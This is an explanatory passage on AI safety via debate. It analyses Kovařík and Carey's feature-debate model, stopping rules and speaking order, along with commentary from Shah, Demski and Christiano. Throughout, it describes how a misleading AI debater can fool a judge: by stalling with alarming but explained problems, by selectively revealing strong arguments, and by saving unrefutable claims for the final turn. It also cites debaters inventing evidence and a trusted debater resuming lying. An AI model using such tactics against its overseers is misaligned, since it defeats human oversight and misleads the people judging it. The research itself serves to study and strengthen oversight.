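Suppose the question is whether a drug trial's result is sound, and it is. The misleading debater correctly points out that the freezer with the blood samples lost power one night, which would normally ruin the result. A backup generator kept the samples cold, but the honest debater has to use a turn to say so.

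Kovařík and Carey build this into a question with a stalling function S(x, y). Here x = 1 means that the problem exists, and y = 1 means that the fix exists:

S(x, y) = 0 if x = 1 and y ≠ 1, and S(x, y) = 1 otherwise.

One construction multiplies the true value of a question, f(w), by a factor S(x, y), where x and y are two further features of the world. The factor is 0 if there is a problem (x = 1) without a fix (y = 1), and 1 otherwise. Under the prior, x and y can take any value between 0 and 1, so the judge gives the problem a probability of zero and the factor makes no difference at first. When the misleading debater reveals that x = 1, the judge's belief drops to 0, because a fix is as improbable as the problem was. When the honest debater reveals that y = 1, the belief returns to where it was. Each debater has then used one argument, and the judge has learned nothing about f.

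An explanation can also take several steps. For example, the honest debater may have to show that the generator started, that it supplied that particular freezer and that the temperature log has no gap. If an explanation has k steps and the judge's belief stays at 0 until all k have been given, the honest side needs k arguments to answer one from the misleading side. A question can contain many such problems, each multiplying f by its own stalling factor.

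Suppose the honest debater needs K arguments for the main case, and the misleading debater raises a new problem every round. Each problem adds k arguments to the honest debater's backlog, and the honest debater makes one argument per round, so the backlog after t rounds is K + (k − 1)t. The table shows how the backlog grows for K = 4.

| Rounds completed | One reply per problem | Two replies per problem | Three replies per problem |
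|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| 10 | 4 | 14 | 24 |

If each problem takes one reply to answer, the honest debater keeps up but never gets to the main case. If each takes two or three, the honest debater falls further behind every round. The backlog starts to shrink only when the misleading debater runs out of problems. If the main case takes K arguments and each problem takes k replies, the honest debater needs K + kd arguments to answer d problems and finish the case. Five problems with three replies each would stretch a four-round case to 19 rounds.

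Stalling can work even if there is no main case to make. Suppose the judge already believes, correctly, that the trial is sound, and each debater has ten arguments. Suppose also that each problem takes one reply. If the world contains at most ten such problems, the honest debater can present all the fixes, before or after anybody raises the problems, and the belief ends at 1. If it contains eleven, the speaking order decides the debate:

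- If the honest debater speaks last, every problem gets its reply and the belief ends at 1.
- If the misleading debater speaks last, the honest debater has presented at most ten fixes before that final turn. At least one problem is still open to attack. The misleading debater raises it, nobody can reply, and the belief ends at 0.

L is then 0 and H is 1, so every answer between 0 and 1 is optimal, including the true one and the worst possible one.

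If each problem takes two replies to answer, six problems are enough for the misleading debater to win, even without speaking last. Raising them takes six of the ten turns, and the honest debater would need twelve arguments to answer them. The judge's belief ends at 0 in both speaking orders, so the only optimal answer is 0. A judge who was right before the debate ends up completely wrong, although every statement in the debate was true.

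How often this would happen depends on how often alarming facts have innocent explanations. To avoid probabilities of zero, suppose the only possible problem is a power cut, its one-part fix is a generator, and each exists independently with probability 0.01. The judge's belief that the trial is sound starts at 0.99, drops to 0.01 when the judge learns of the power cut, and rises to 1 when the judge learns of the generator. In 99 of 100 cases with a power cut there was no generator, so the judge is right to drop the belief, and stalling misleads the judge only in the other one. But as with the hall light, this rare failure becomes common if the judge's prior is wrong. A misleading debater would therefore do best with objections that sound much worse than they usually are.

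### Whether an uninformative debate is a failure

All these debates count as failures under Kovařík and Carey's debate error, but they affect the judge very differently. The table compares the judge's belief before and after each debate when both sides argue as well as they can.

| Debate | True answer | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five coins are heads, three arguments each | 1 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
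| The conjunction in the proof of Proposition 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd number of heads, three arguments each | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Trial with six problems, two replies per problem, ten arguments each | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher (not the Nisarg Shah who wrote the lecture slides on zero-sum games), objected to the debate error. Shah would measure whether the judge's beliefs are more accurate after the debate than before it. By that measure, the debate about odd and even neither helped nor hurt, because the judge started and ended at 1/2. Shah accepts that debate can't settle every question, as long as it doesn't mislead people about the ones it can't settle. In an ordinary-language debate, Shah would hope for an answer like "this debate is too short to tell".

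This objection makes Proposition 10 much less damaging to debate. Both questions that prove it leave the judge's belief unchanged, so the proposition shows that a short debate can be useless, not that it can mislead. The coins that all show heads even count as a modest success on Shah's measure, because the judge moves towards the truth. The trial, however, is a failure on either measure, and so is the hall light with both switches up, where the judge's belief can go from 0.18 to 0.9 when the truth is 0.

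Kovařík replied with the case of somebody who has a vague opinion and doesn't trust it enough to act on it. This person runs a debate, becomes convinced that its outcome is correct and acts on that. They need the outcome to be true, and it helps little that their earlier opinion was no better, because they wouldn't have acted on it. Kovařík granted that Shah's measure is also reasonable, and that the choice between the two measures probably depends on the application.

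The reply doesn't quite fit Kovařík and Carey's version of the question about odd and even, because both debaters answer 1/2 and nobody is likely to mistake that for a confident verdict. The reply fits much better if the debaters may answer only "yes" or "no". The judge's belief of 1/2 then produces a tie, a random draw picks the outcome, and the person who asked gets a plain "yes" that is wrong half the time. In the five-heads example, both debaters agree on "no". The person might have guessed "no" without a debate, but would have known it was a guess. So whether an uninformative debate is harmless depends on whether the person who acts on the outcome can see how little the debate established.

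Debate can also do only limited harm to a judge who understands the debaters' incentives. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) model two debaters who argue for opposite answers and can send any message without penalty. An ideal judge can always ignore the messages, and so needn't do worse than with no debate. But the debaters have an equilibrium in which their messages carry no information about the answer, so competition doesn't guarantee any improvement either. Less than ideal judges lack this protection. When Chen and colleagues had language models look for errors in another model's work, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better debater working alone for four of the six pairs of models they tried. Those debaters sometimes invented evidence, but the drug trial shows that a naive judge can end up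 worse off even when nobody does.

Shah proposes handling all three types of question by letting the debaters challenge each other's claims about parts of the question. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that with such challenges, a judge may need to inspect only about log n bits for a question about n bits. Kovařík agreed that challenges would resolve these examples, but suspected that other rules would have their own hard questions. For any judge and set of rules, there may be a limit to the length of argument a debater can convey, in which case a true claim that needs a longer argument will lose.

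If that is right, debaters need a way to say that a question is too hard to explain, and this answer should win only when it is true. Otherwise they would give it to every question. The payoffs in the debate about odd and even happen to meet this requirement. With three arguments each, the answer 1/2 beats the true answer by a margin of 1/2, but with five each, the true answer wins by the same margin.

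## Questions on which a short debate comes close to the truth

On the questions where a short debate fails, the effect of one feature on the answer depends on the others, as with the two switches in the hall. Kovařík and Carey also describe two classes of question on which a short debate does better. In one, each argument counts for the same amount whatever else the judge has heard. In the other, there is a limit to how much each feature can change the answer, and that limit shrinks quickly from one feature to the next.

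### Arguments that add up

People often decide by weighing pros and cons. To judge whether a used car is reliable, someone might weigh a full service history against a warning light. Kovařík and Carey consider it a reasonable approximation to treat such points as independent evidence, and an especially good one when the points are questionnaire answers from separate respondents.

Their model has an unknown fact X, equal to 1 if the car is reliable and 0 if it isn't. Among reliable cars, and among unreliable ones, knowing one feature doesn't help to predict another. The debaters argue about how likely it is that X = 1, so the true answer f(w) is the probability a judge would reach after seeing every feature. If an unreliable car happens to look good in every respect, the true answer is close to 1 even though X is 0.

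The arithmetic is easiest in *log-odds*. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of those odds. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have log-odds of about 2.2 and −2.2. When the judge learns the value of feature j, Bayes' rule adds a fixed amount to the log-odds:

evⱼ = log( P(wⱼ | X = 1) / P(wⱼ | X = 0) ).

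If a full service history is 20 times as common among reliable cars as among unreliable ones, it adds log 20, or about 3, to a judge's log-odds that the car is reliable. This amount is the argument's ev. It raises the judge's probability from 0.5 to 0.95, or from 0.1 to 0.69. A judge who starts at log-odds p₀ and hears several arguments ends at p₀ plus the sum of their ev values. An argument's strength is the absolute value of its ev.

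The statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing added up evidence this way to break German naval codes in the Second World War, and Good named the quantity ev the *weight of evidence*. Turing's unit was the *deciban*, a tenth of the weight that multiplies the odds by ten. One deciban turns even odds into about 5 to 4, and Good's *Weight of Evidence* describes it as roughly the smallest weight that human judgment can perceive. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses the same unit to measure how far successive pieces of evidence move a language model, whatever its initial belief.

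Even a debate that conveyed all the evidence perfectly would sometimes reach the wrong answer, because complete evidence can favour the wrong side. Good (2003), in *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence*, recalls Turing's theorem that if the total weight of evidence follows a bell curve, its variance is twice its average, measured in natural-log units. If the total weight favours the truth by 4 on average, its standard deviation is about 2.8, and it favours the wrong side about 8% of the time.

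### One optimal answer

Here are some invented strengths for the car. The buyer starts with even odds, and everything else about the car is irrelevant.

| For the car | Strength | Against the car | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full service history | 3 | Warning light | 2 |
| Low mileage | 1 | Rust | 0.5 |
| One previous owner | 0.3 | Low price | 0.2 |
| New tyres | 0.1 | | |

The high side draws on the left-hand pile and the low side on the right-hand pile. Neither has any reason to reveal an argument from the other's pile, and a side that runs out can mention something irrelevant. An argument's strength doesn't depend on what the opponent says, so if each side can reveal N arguments, both do best by revealing their N strongest.

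The order in which a debater reveals those N arguments does not affect the sum if the number of rounds is fixed, but putting the strongest first is safest if the judge might stop early. Kovařík and Carey assume this order when they work out how soon a judge could stop without changing the result.

The final log-odds are therefore

p₀ + (sum of the N strongest arguments for) − (sum of the N strongest arguments against),

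whoever opens. This makes L and H, the final beliefs under the two speaking orders, equal. By Lemma 8, the only optimal answer is the probability that corresponds to this sum, which is Kovařík and Carey's Corollary 12. They assume that the strengths have an upper limit and that each side has a strongest set of N arguments to choose.

After one round, the buyer's log-odds are 3 − 2 = 1, for a belief of 0.73. After two rounds they are 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, for a belief of 0.82. The full evidence gives 4.4 − 2.7 = 1.7, so the true answer is 0.85. Two rounds bring the buyer within 0.03 of the true answer, whereas Proposition 9 would require seven, one for each relevant feature.

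In log-odds, the true answer differs from the judge's final belief by

(strength left in the pile for) − (strength left in the pile against).

After two rounds, 0.4 remains on one side and 0.2 on the other, a difference of 0.2. Large remainders do no harm if they are equal, and a given difference matters less when the belief is already near 0 or 1. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 2 increases the probability from 0.5 to 0.88, but raising them from 4 to 6 increases it only from 0.98 to 0.998.

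### Many weak arguments against a few strong ones

Corollary 12 guarantees a single optimal answer, but that answer can be badly wrong. Suppose the truth has 20 arguments of strength 0.5 and the falsehood has three of strength 2, again with even prior odds. The full evidence comes to 10 − 6 = 4 in favour of the truth, so the true answer is 0.98.

| Rounds | Strength for the truth | Strength for the falsehood | Judge's belief in the truth |
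|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 13 | 6.5 | 6 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 8 | 6 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 10 | 6 | 0.98 |

The truth does not take the lead until round 13. After three rounds the error is 0.97, twice what it was before anybody spoke, so this debate fails even by Rohin Shah's measure. Reversing the speaking order would not reveal the problem, because the result is the same either way.

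The weak arguments are also hard for a human judge to weigh. A strength of 0.5 is about 2.2 decibans, only a little more than Good's smallest perceptible weight. A judge who ignored arguments of that strength would remain convinced of the falsehood through all 20 rounds.

Kovařík and Carey conclude that debates in both of their favourable classes are approximately truth-promoting long before they fully converge. For independent evidence, this holds only if the unused evidence on the two sides soon becomes small or nearly equal in weight. The car example meets this condition because the strongest points make up most of the weight on each side.

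A short debate can leave the judge no closer to the truth even when the evidence is independent, as in a questionnaire. Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question, each independently right with probability 0.6. In a typical case, about 600 are right and 400 wrong, and each answer shifts the judge's log-odds by log 1.5, or about 0.4. In a debate of 100 rounds, one side reveals 100 right answers and the other reveals 100 wrong ones, so the judge's belief stays at 0.5. It would start to favour the truth only in round 401, when the misleading debater has run out of wrong answers. A random sample of 50 respondents, a quarter of the number revealed in the debate, would typically split 30 to 20, which is enough to raise the judge's belief in the truth to 0.98.

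### When the evidence overlaps

Independence rules out all the difficult questions from the earlier examples, including the hall light, the coins and the drug trial. It also rules out repetition. Suppose a mechanic's report on the car has strength 1.5, a phone call from the mechanic repeating it would have strength 1.4 alone, and low mileage has strength 0.8. A debater allowed two arguments should use the report and the mileage, for a total of 2.3, because the report and the call together are worth little more than 1.5.

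The judge can still add up the weights of the arguments by counting only what each one contributes beyond the earlier ones. Good writes that the weight of two pieces of evidence is the weight of the first plus the weight of the second given the first. An exact repetition therefore has weight 0. But the value of an argument then depends on what the judge has already heard, so the proof of Corollary 12 no longer works.

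A careless judge who adds weights of 1.5 and 1.4 from observations that depend on each other reaches a belief of 0.95 when 0.82 is right. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a study of forecasting by language models, warns of this over-counting. It also reports that a model asked directly for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio gave weights that were too large and often had the wrong sign. The model did better when it scored the evidence separately under each outcome. A wrong sign is especially harmful in a debate because it makes an argument for one side count for the other, and the opponent can then use it.

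Good's example of roughly independent evidence is a criminal trial, where motive, opportunity and ability each provide different information about the accused. Even there, jurors can easily count evidence twice, so Good warns them not to treat the fact that the accused is on trial as evidence of guilt, since the reasons for the prosecution overlap with the evidence they are about to hear.

### Features that matter less and less

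In Kovařík and Carey's second class, each argument reveals only part of a feature. A debater might tell the judge which city somebody lives in, but not the address. In the formal version, each feature is a number between 0 and 1 written in binary, and each argument reveals the next bit of one feature. The first bit shows whether the feature lies in the lower or upper half of its range, the second narrows it to a quarter, and so on. The debaters can't skip bits, and they still can't lie.

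As an example, take the cost of a building as a fraction of the largest possible budget. Steel can use up to half of that budget, labour up to a quarter, the next item up to an eighth, and so on without end. If wᵢ is the cost of item i as a fraction of its own maximum, then the answer is

f(w) = w₁/2 + w₂/4 + w₃/8 + …

More generally, Kovařík and Carey require that changing feature i alone, even from 0 to 1, changes the answer by at most C/2ⁱ for some constant C. For the building, C = 1. This condition is an example of *Lipschitz continuity*, and they call the constant L.

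The misleading debater can waste every turn on tiny items. The honest debater can still narrow down the answer alone, by always revealing a bit of whichever item leaves the most money uncertain:

- first, one bit of feature 1;
- then one bit each of features 1 and 2;
- then one bit each of features 1, 2 and 3, and so on.

After n such passes the debater has made 1 + 2 + … + n arguments. Feature 1 has had n bits revealed, feature 2 has had n − 1, and feature i has had n − i + 1. The remaining range of feature i is therefore 1/2ⁿ⁻ⁱ⁺¹. Multiplying by C/2ⁱ, the most that the feature can matter, gives C/2ⁿ⁺¹, the same for each of the first n features. The features that nobody has touched can together change the answer by at most C/2ⁿ. The total uncertainty is

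n × C/2ⁿ⁺¹ + C/2ⁿ = C(n + 2)/2ⁿ⁺¹.

The judge's belief is an average over the worlds that fit the revealed bits, and the answer in each of those worlds is within this limit of the truth. Either debater can enforce the limit alone, so the final belief is close to f(w) whoever speaks first, and Lemma 8 then bounds the debate error. For the building, 45 rounds reduce the error to at most 0.011. Proposition 9 gives no bound here for any number of rounds, because the building's cost depends on infinitely many items.

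Kovařík and Carey's Proposition 13 states a simpler bound, C/2^⌊√N⌋ for N rounds, where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. This bound is too optimistic for some short debates because the last step of their proof replaces n/2ⁿ with 1/2ⁿ, which drops a factor of n.

| Rounds N | Bound from the proof, C = 1 | Proposition 13, C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.313 | 0.25 |
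| 15 | 0.109 | 0.125 |
| 36 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| 55 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The building example shows that the simpler formula is false at N = 1. Suppose every item costs its maximum, so the true answer is 1. The judge, however, is almost certain that exactly one of the first 30 items costs anything, that it costs half its maximum, and that all the tiny later items cost their maximum. The high side's best argument is that steel's cost is in the upper half of its range. The judge concludes that steel is the one item that costs something, which puts the total at about 1/4. The low side reveals a bit of a later item, which the judge expected, so the estimate stays at about 1/4 and the error is about 0.75.

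From 51 rounds on, the proof supports the simpler formula, because the lost factor of n matters less and less. The slip doesn't affect the main idea that limits on how much each feature matters give a limit on the error.

This is useful only if the limits fall steeply. If 1,000 features counted equally, revealing the first bit of 100 of them would lower the guaranteed error only from 1 to 0.95. Conjunctions fit even worse. In a claim that ten features are all present, the tenth can change the answer by 1, so C has to be at least 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The bound then guarantees nothing before round 91, although a debater could settle the question by revealing ten bits.

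### Which real questions qualify

Kovařík and Carey leave open which real debates have independent evidence or features of limited importance. When presenting the paper, Kovařík called these favourable cases quite restrictive, because people often don't know in advance when new arguments will start to matter less. Kovařík also thought most real debates are better than the worst case, in which any new argument can overturn everything before it.

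Research on simple decision rules gives some idea of how often a few considerations are enough. Şimşek, in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, examined 51 datasets from fields such as medicine, sport and economics. The task was to say which of two things ranks higher on some measure, such as which of two houses will bring the better return. Şimşek fitted models that add up weighted attributes, and checked whether each weight was large enough that the later ones together could never outweigh it, as in 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125. With yes-or-no attributes, only 17% of the models had such weights on average, and in 32 of the datasets fewer than 1% did.

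Yet the most heavily weighted attribute on which the two things being compared differed usually pointed the same way as the full sum. In the median dataset this happened in 96% of comparisons with yes-or-no attributes, and in 85% when the attributes kept their original numbers. This is encouraging for short debates on independent evidence, because with even prior odds the stronger of the two opening arguments decides who leads after one round, much as that attribute decides the comparison here. It would then be unusual for three strong points to mislead while 20 weak ones point to the right answer, at least on questions like these, with between three and 21 attributes. But the full sum was right only 74% of the time on average with yes-or-no attributes, and agreeing with it on which side is ahead is easier than getting the probability right.

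Part of the explanation may be that the attributes are not independent. *Evaluating the coherence of Take-the-best in structured environments* (Lee and Zhang, 2012) studies a rule that bases its decision on the best single clue. According to the paper, the rule relies on earlier clues being more important than later ones and on earlier clues predicting what later ones would show. This predictability makes a short search more reliable, but it violates the independence assumed in Corollary 12. A judge who hears several correlated points and adds up their full weights will be overconfident, even if the total favors the right side.

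Large surveys remain hard for either kind of debate, because no single answer matters much and there are too many answers to reveal. Li and colleagues' protocol works better when the majority is clear, because Alice can state the whole tally and Bob needs to check only a few of the answers she cites.

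## Speaking order, time limits and stopping rules

Who speaks last makes no difference when the evidence is independent, but it decides the debate in the hall with both switches up. If one debater answers 0.9 and the other 0.18, whoever speaks last wins by 0.72.

Corollary 11 in Kovařík and Carey's paper extends this to any two optimal answers. The last speaker wins by the distance between them. Suppose the last speaker gave the higher answer. The judge's belief then ends at H, which is at least as high as both answers, so the last speaker's answer is closer to H by the gap between the two answers. If the last speaker gave the lower answer, the belief ends at L and the same reasoning applies in reverse.

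The answer with the higher payoff becomes the outcome, so a coin toss that decides who speaks last also decides which of two optimal answers wins. Kovařík and Carey don't see the unfairness itself as a direct concern, because the designer can randomise the order or have both sides argue at once. These remedies are fair to the debaters but don't bring the judge closer to the truth. Randomising the order doesn't change L or H. Suppose instead that the two debaters in the hall make their single arguments simultaneously, one for "on" and the other for "off". Each does best by revealing a randomly chosen switch about 62% of the time and mentioning the carpet otherwise. The judge then gives an average probability of 0.62 to the light being on, although it is off.

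If the designer fixes the order instead, the last speaker has to stop the first from choosing a nearby answer. Kovařík and Carey note that the last speaker should toss a coin to choose between L and H. This earns, on average, half the distance between L and H, or 0.36 in the hall.

### Reversing the order as a test

Let d be the distance between L and H. The truth's distances to L and to H add up to at least d, so at least one of them is d/2 or more. L and H are both optimal answers, so optimal debaters can settle on an answer that is wrong by at least d/2. The bound is exact when the truth lies at the midpoint, (L + H)/2. (Kovařík and Carey's formula for the midpoint mistakenly has a minus sign.) Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the speaking order as a simple check. If the result changes a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting.

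The check works best if the designer assigns the answers 0 and 1. A debater gains nothing by pushing the judge's belief past their own answer, so debaters who chose 0.5 and 0.55 might stop at those values, which would hide most of the gap between L and H. Two debaters with the same answer have no reason to argue. With answers of 0 and 1, every change in the judge's belief matters to both sides, and the final beliefs under the two orders are L and H.

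A large change is a bad sign, but finding no change isn't reassuring. The table shows the test applied to debates from the earlier examples.

| Debate | L | H | Error shown by the test (d/2) | Largest error under optimal play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall light, both switches up, one argument each | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.9 |
| Drug trial, eleven problems with one reply each, ten arguments each | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
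| Five heads, three arguments each | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Odd number of heads, three arguments each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 20 weak true arguments against three strong misleading ones, three rounds | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.97 |

The last three debates pass perfectly. In the two coin debates, the misleading side wins by keeping quiet, which works in either speaking order. The last debate has independent evidence, so it passes no matter how wrong the result is.

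### Judges who react to the order

The proof that speaking last never hurts assumes that the judge's belief depends only on what the debaters revealed. Kovařík and Carey mention that real debates may favour the first speaker instead, through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first thing one hears. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had people judge debates about detective stories, and rewrote one side's speeches to exploit anchoring. They estimate that this moved verdicts towards that side by 9.2 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.4 to 20.4, so the effect could be zero.

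Language models acting as judges may instead favor the second speaker. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with three turns per debater and Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. The second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings of models. Carro and colleagues point out that the second speaker gets an extra chance to attack and that nobody can refute the final word. The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether this advantage made the verdicts less accurate. The advantage also complicates the reversal test, because a change in the verdict may come from the judge's bias toward one speaking position rather than from the arguments available.

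Speaking last can also help before a fully rational judge. In *The first and last word in debates*, D'Agostino and Seidmann (2020) model a trial in which witnesses can't lie and each side presents its evidence once. If both sides have the same witnesses, neither can prefer to go first, because whoever goes second can present anything the first side left out. But if the sides have different witnesses, going first can help by committing a litigant to a course it would otherwise be tempted to abandon. Going first can also help if the rules limit how much of its evidence a side may present. Feature debate has such a limit, so the last-mover advantage may disappear if the judge isn't naive.

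A different problem arises when the speakers don't oppose each other. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, study a committee of experts who speak in turn and each want to look well informed. Suppose each expert's private information is right two times in three. If the first two say "guilty", the third will say "guilty" too, even if their own information points to innocence, because the first two are more likely to be right. Every later speaker will do the same. A long queue of such experts agrees on the wrong verdict one time in five, and adding more experts doesn't help, whereas a secret majority vote among enough of them would almost never be wrong.

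Letting the junior members speak first is an ancient remedy that Ottaviani and Sørensen trace to the Talmud, but it isn't always the best order. In their example, four experts are right with probabilities of about 0.63, 0.64, 0.74 and 0.83. If the two weakest speak first and agree, the third can't credibly disagree, but the strongest still can. The committee does better if the 0.83 expert speaks third and the 0.74 expert speaks last.

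Language models that cooperate on a question and then vote seem to do better when the strongest model speaks first, the opposite of the Talmud's rule. *When Order Matters* (2026) compares groups of one strong and two weak models, and finds that when the strong model speaks last, it has less influence and the group is less accurate. In a debate game, the risk of following earlier speakers arises mainly when debaters choose their answers, because once they have committed to different answers, neither gains by agreeing with the other. This is a reason to have both debaters answer at the same time.

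### Stopping after a fixed number of rounds

The simplest rule is a fixed limit on the debate's length, which Kovařík and Carey assume in their propositions. The limit need not be short. When debaters can challenge each other's claims, the logarithmic bound of Brown-Cohen and colleagues applies only to how much of the transcript the judge inspects, so the full transcript can be much longer.

The main weakness of a fixed limit is that the debaters know when the debate will end. Abram Demski (2020), in *How should AI debate be judged?*, points out that they can save indefensible statements for the final turn. One turn earlier, they can make statements that nobody could refute in a single turn, and so on back through the debate. Demski would instead give the debate the same chance of ending after every argument, so that every statement faces the same expected scrutiny.

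Suppose the debate has a one in ten chance of ending after each argument, and the misleading debater in the drug trial reveals the power cut. If the other debater can explain it in one argument, the objection goes unanswered 10% of the time, no matter when the misleading debater raises it. If the explanation takes three arguments, it finishes on the fifth argument after the objection, because the debaters alternate. The debate lasts that long only 59% of the time. Random stopping removes the special value of the last turn, but it doesn't prevent stalling from working, and it ends one debate in ten after a single argument.

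### Stopping when the trailing side can't catch up

For independent evidence, Kovařík and Carey describe a way to stop early without changing the winner. Suppose both debaters reveal their strongest arguments first, and the trailing debater's latest argument, in round n of N, had strength s. None of the N − n arguments that this debater has left can be stronger, so together they can shift the log-odds by at most

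(N − n)s.

If that is too little to carry the judge's belief past the midpoint between the two answers, the trailing debater can't win.

Suppose the 20 true arguments of strength 0.5 face three misleading ones of strength 2, with even prior odds, answers of 1 and 0, and a limit of ten rounds. After two rounds, the truth trails by 3 and could still gain 8 × 0.5 = 4. After three rounds, it trails by 4.5 and could gain only 3.5, so the judge stops the debate. The false answer wins, as it would have after all ten rounds. Stopping early saves seven rounds, but it leaves the judge more confident than the full debate would justify, with a belief in the truth of 0.01 instead of 0.27. If the limit were 20 rounds, the judge would keep listening until round 13, when the truth takes the lead and the other side has no relevant arguments left.

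Kovařík and Carey also use the strength of the latest arguments to estimate how far the judge is from the true answer. If the question depends on K features, at most K − 2N remain after N rounds, and each is at most as strong as the stronger argument in the latest round. Multiplying the number of remaining features by that argument's strength gives a bound on the error in log-odds. The bound holds only if every argument so far was relevant. In the ten-round debate just described, K is 23, so the formula gives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, but the judge's log-odds are off by 5. The misleading side spent seven turns on irrelevant features, so ten relevant ones remain instead of three.

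Both calculations fail if a debater holds strong arguments back, because the judge would then underestimate what the trailing side has left. *Effective persuasion* (2011) finds that the opening speaker should start with weaker arguments if each further gain in the audience's belief matters less to that speaker and a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps.

### Stopping at a confidence threshold

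A judge might prefer to stop on reaching, say, 91% confidence in either answer. Kovařík and Carey describe a type of question on which this rule fails badly. Suppose ten features each equal 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, and the question is whether the number of 1s is odd. Suppose also that all ten actually equal 1, so the number is even.

| Features revealed, all equal to 1 | Judge's belief that the number is odd |
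|---|---|
| 0 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.917 |
| 2 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.934 |
| 4 | 0.057 |
| 5 | 0.952 |
| 6 | 0.039 |
| 7 | 0.971 |
| 8 | 0.020 |
| 9 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0 |

The judge always expects the remaining features to be 0, so each new 1 reverses the verdict. At the start, the judge is 90.9% confident in the true answer, just short of the threshold. The misleading debater then reveals one feature, and the judge becomes 91.7% confident in the false answer, which passes the threshold and ends the debate. A stricter threshold doesn't reliably prevent this. If the debaters keep revealing features, thresholds of 95%, 97% and 99% end the debate on the false answer, while 98% ends it on the true one.

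Rohin Shah objected that a judge in such a surprising world should be surprised. Ten 1s in a row have a probability of one in 10²⁰, and large surprises would be rare in worlds drawn from the judge's prior. Kovařík agreed that an error in a very unlikely world is not a flaw, but replied that a judge with a wrong prior would behave this way in typical worlds too. Shah answered that any method of aligning AI has to assume that the information people give it is roughly correct.

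Under the 91% rule, the first disclosure about any feature ends the debate, because a 0 makes the judge 91.7% confident in "even" and a 1 makes the judge 91.7% confident in "odd". If the world contains both a 0 and a 1, whoever speaks first wins, so the threshold replaces the last-mover advantage with a first-mover advantage. With a random speaking order and a correct prior, the judge is wrong in about 4.8% of worlds, which is better than the 9.1% from always guessing "even". But if each feature actually has a 50% chance of being 1, the judge is still 91.7% confident and is wrong in half of all worlds.

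Thresholds work much better on evidence that nobody has selected. The statistician Abraham Wald's sequential test, for example, adds up evidence as it arrives and stops when the total crosses an upper or lower limit. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) uses it to decide after each round whether cooperating models have reached agreement. The test treats the scores from successive rounds as independent draws from one distribution, which depends only on whether the models have reached agreement. Debaters who choose what to reveal next violate this assumption, even when the features are independent. With the three strong misleading arguments, a judge with an 80% threshold would stop after the first round, 82% confident in the false answer.

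### Scoring an unfinished debate

In feature debate, every revealed fact is true, so the judge can update on whatever was revealed before time ran out. The judge's task is harder when the debaters make claims that nobody has had time to check. In Demski's example, the judge can add only two numbers at a time and wants the total of a long list. One debater might say that the total is 91, because the first half adds up to 50 and the second to 41. The opponent can dispute one of the halves, and they can keep splitting the list until they disagree about a single pair, which the judge can check. If the debate stops before then, the judge has to decide without being able to check the disputed sum.

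One option is for the judge to favour whichever answer seems more likely to be true. Demski argues that this gives poor training signals both early and late in training. Early on, both debaters make many false statements, so catching one false statement is weak evidence of who has the right total, and the judge has little reason to reward the catch. Later, suppose one debater answers first and nearly always picks the true answer, which leaves the other to defend a false one. The judge comes to trust the first debater and to dismiss objections as probable lies. The first debater, whom scrutiny had made honest, can then start lying again without losing.

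Demski's alternatives also have problems. Treating every unrefuted statement as true, as school debates often do, rewards the debater who speaks last. If the first debater to say something checkably false loses, a debater with the wrong total does best by refusing to break it down.

The worry about trust applies only if the judge knows which debater is more likely to be right. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, suggested asking yes-or-no questions and assigning each debater a side, and Demski agreed that this greatly reduces the problem. Simultaneous answers also hide which debater is more trustworthy, but Demski expected well-trained debaters to give the same answer, which leaves nothing to learn from. Shah proposed discarding those cases and drawing new answers or a new question.

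Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 debate proposal, answered Demski with a rule that depends on the remaining time T:

- If T = 0, the judge makes a best guess from what the debaters have said.
- If T = N + 1 and nobody challenges anything, the judge assumes that each debater could have defended every statement in a debate of length N.
- If the debaters disagree about a sub-claim when T = N + 1, they hold a debate of length N about it, and the judge decides the whole debate on that sub-claim alone.

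The last rule comes from debate experiments at OpenAI in late 2019. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe this period of research in *Writeup*. Christiano said a newer version returned to the original question afterwards.

Nine units of time are enough to settle a debate about the total of 1,024 numbers. Each challenge halves the list in dispute, so the ninth leaves a pair that the judge can add. With only four units, the debate would end on a list of 64 numbers, and the judge would have to guess their sum. Christiano holds that the judge should then stay uncertain about the total of the full list too, and should ignore two conflicting claims when no time is left to test them. This removes the reward for saving an unsupported claim until the end.

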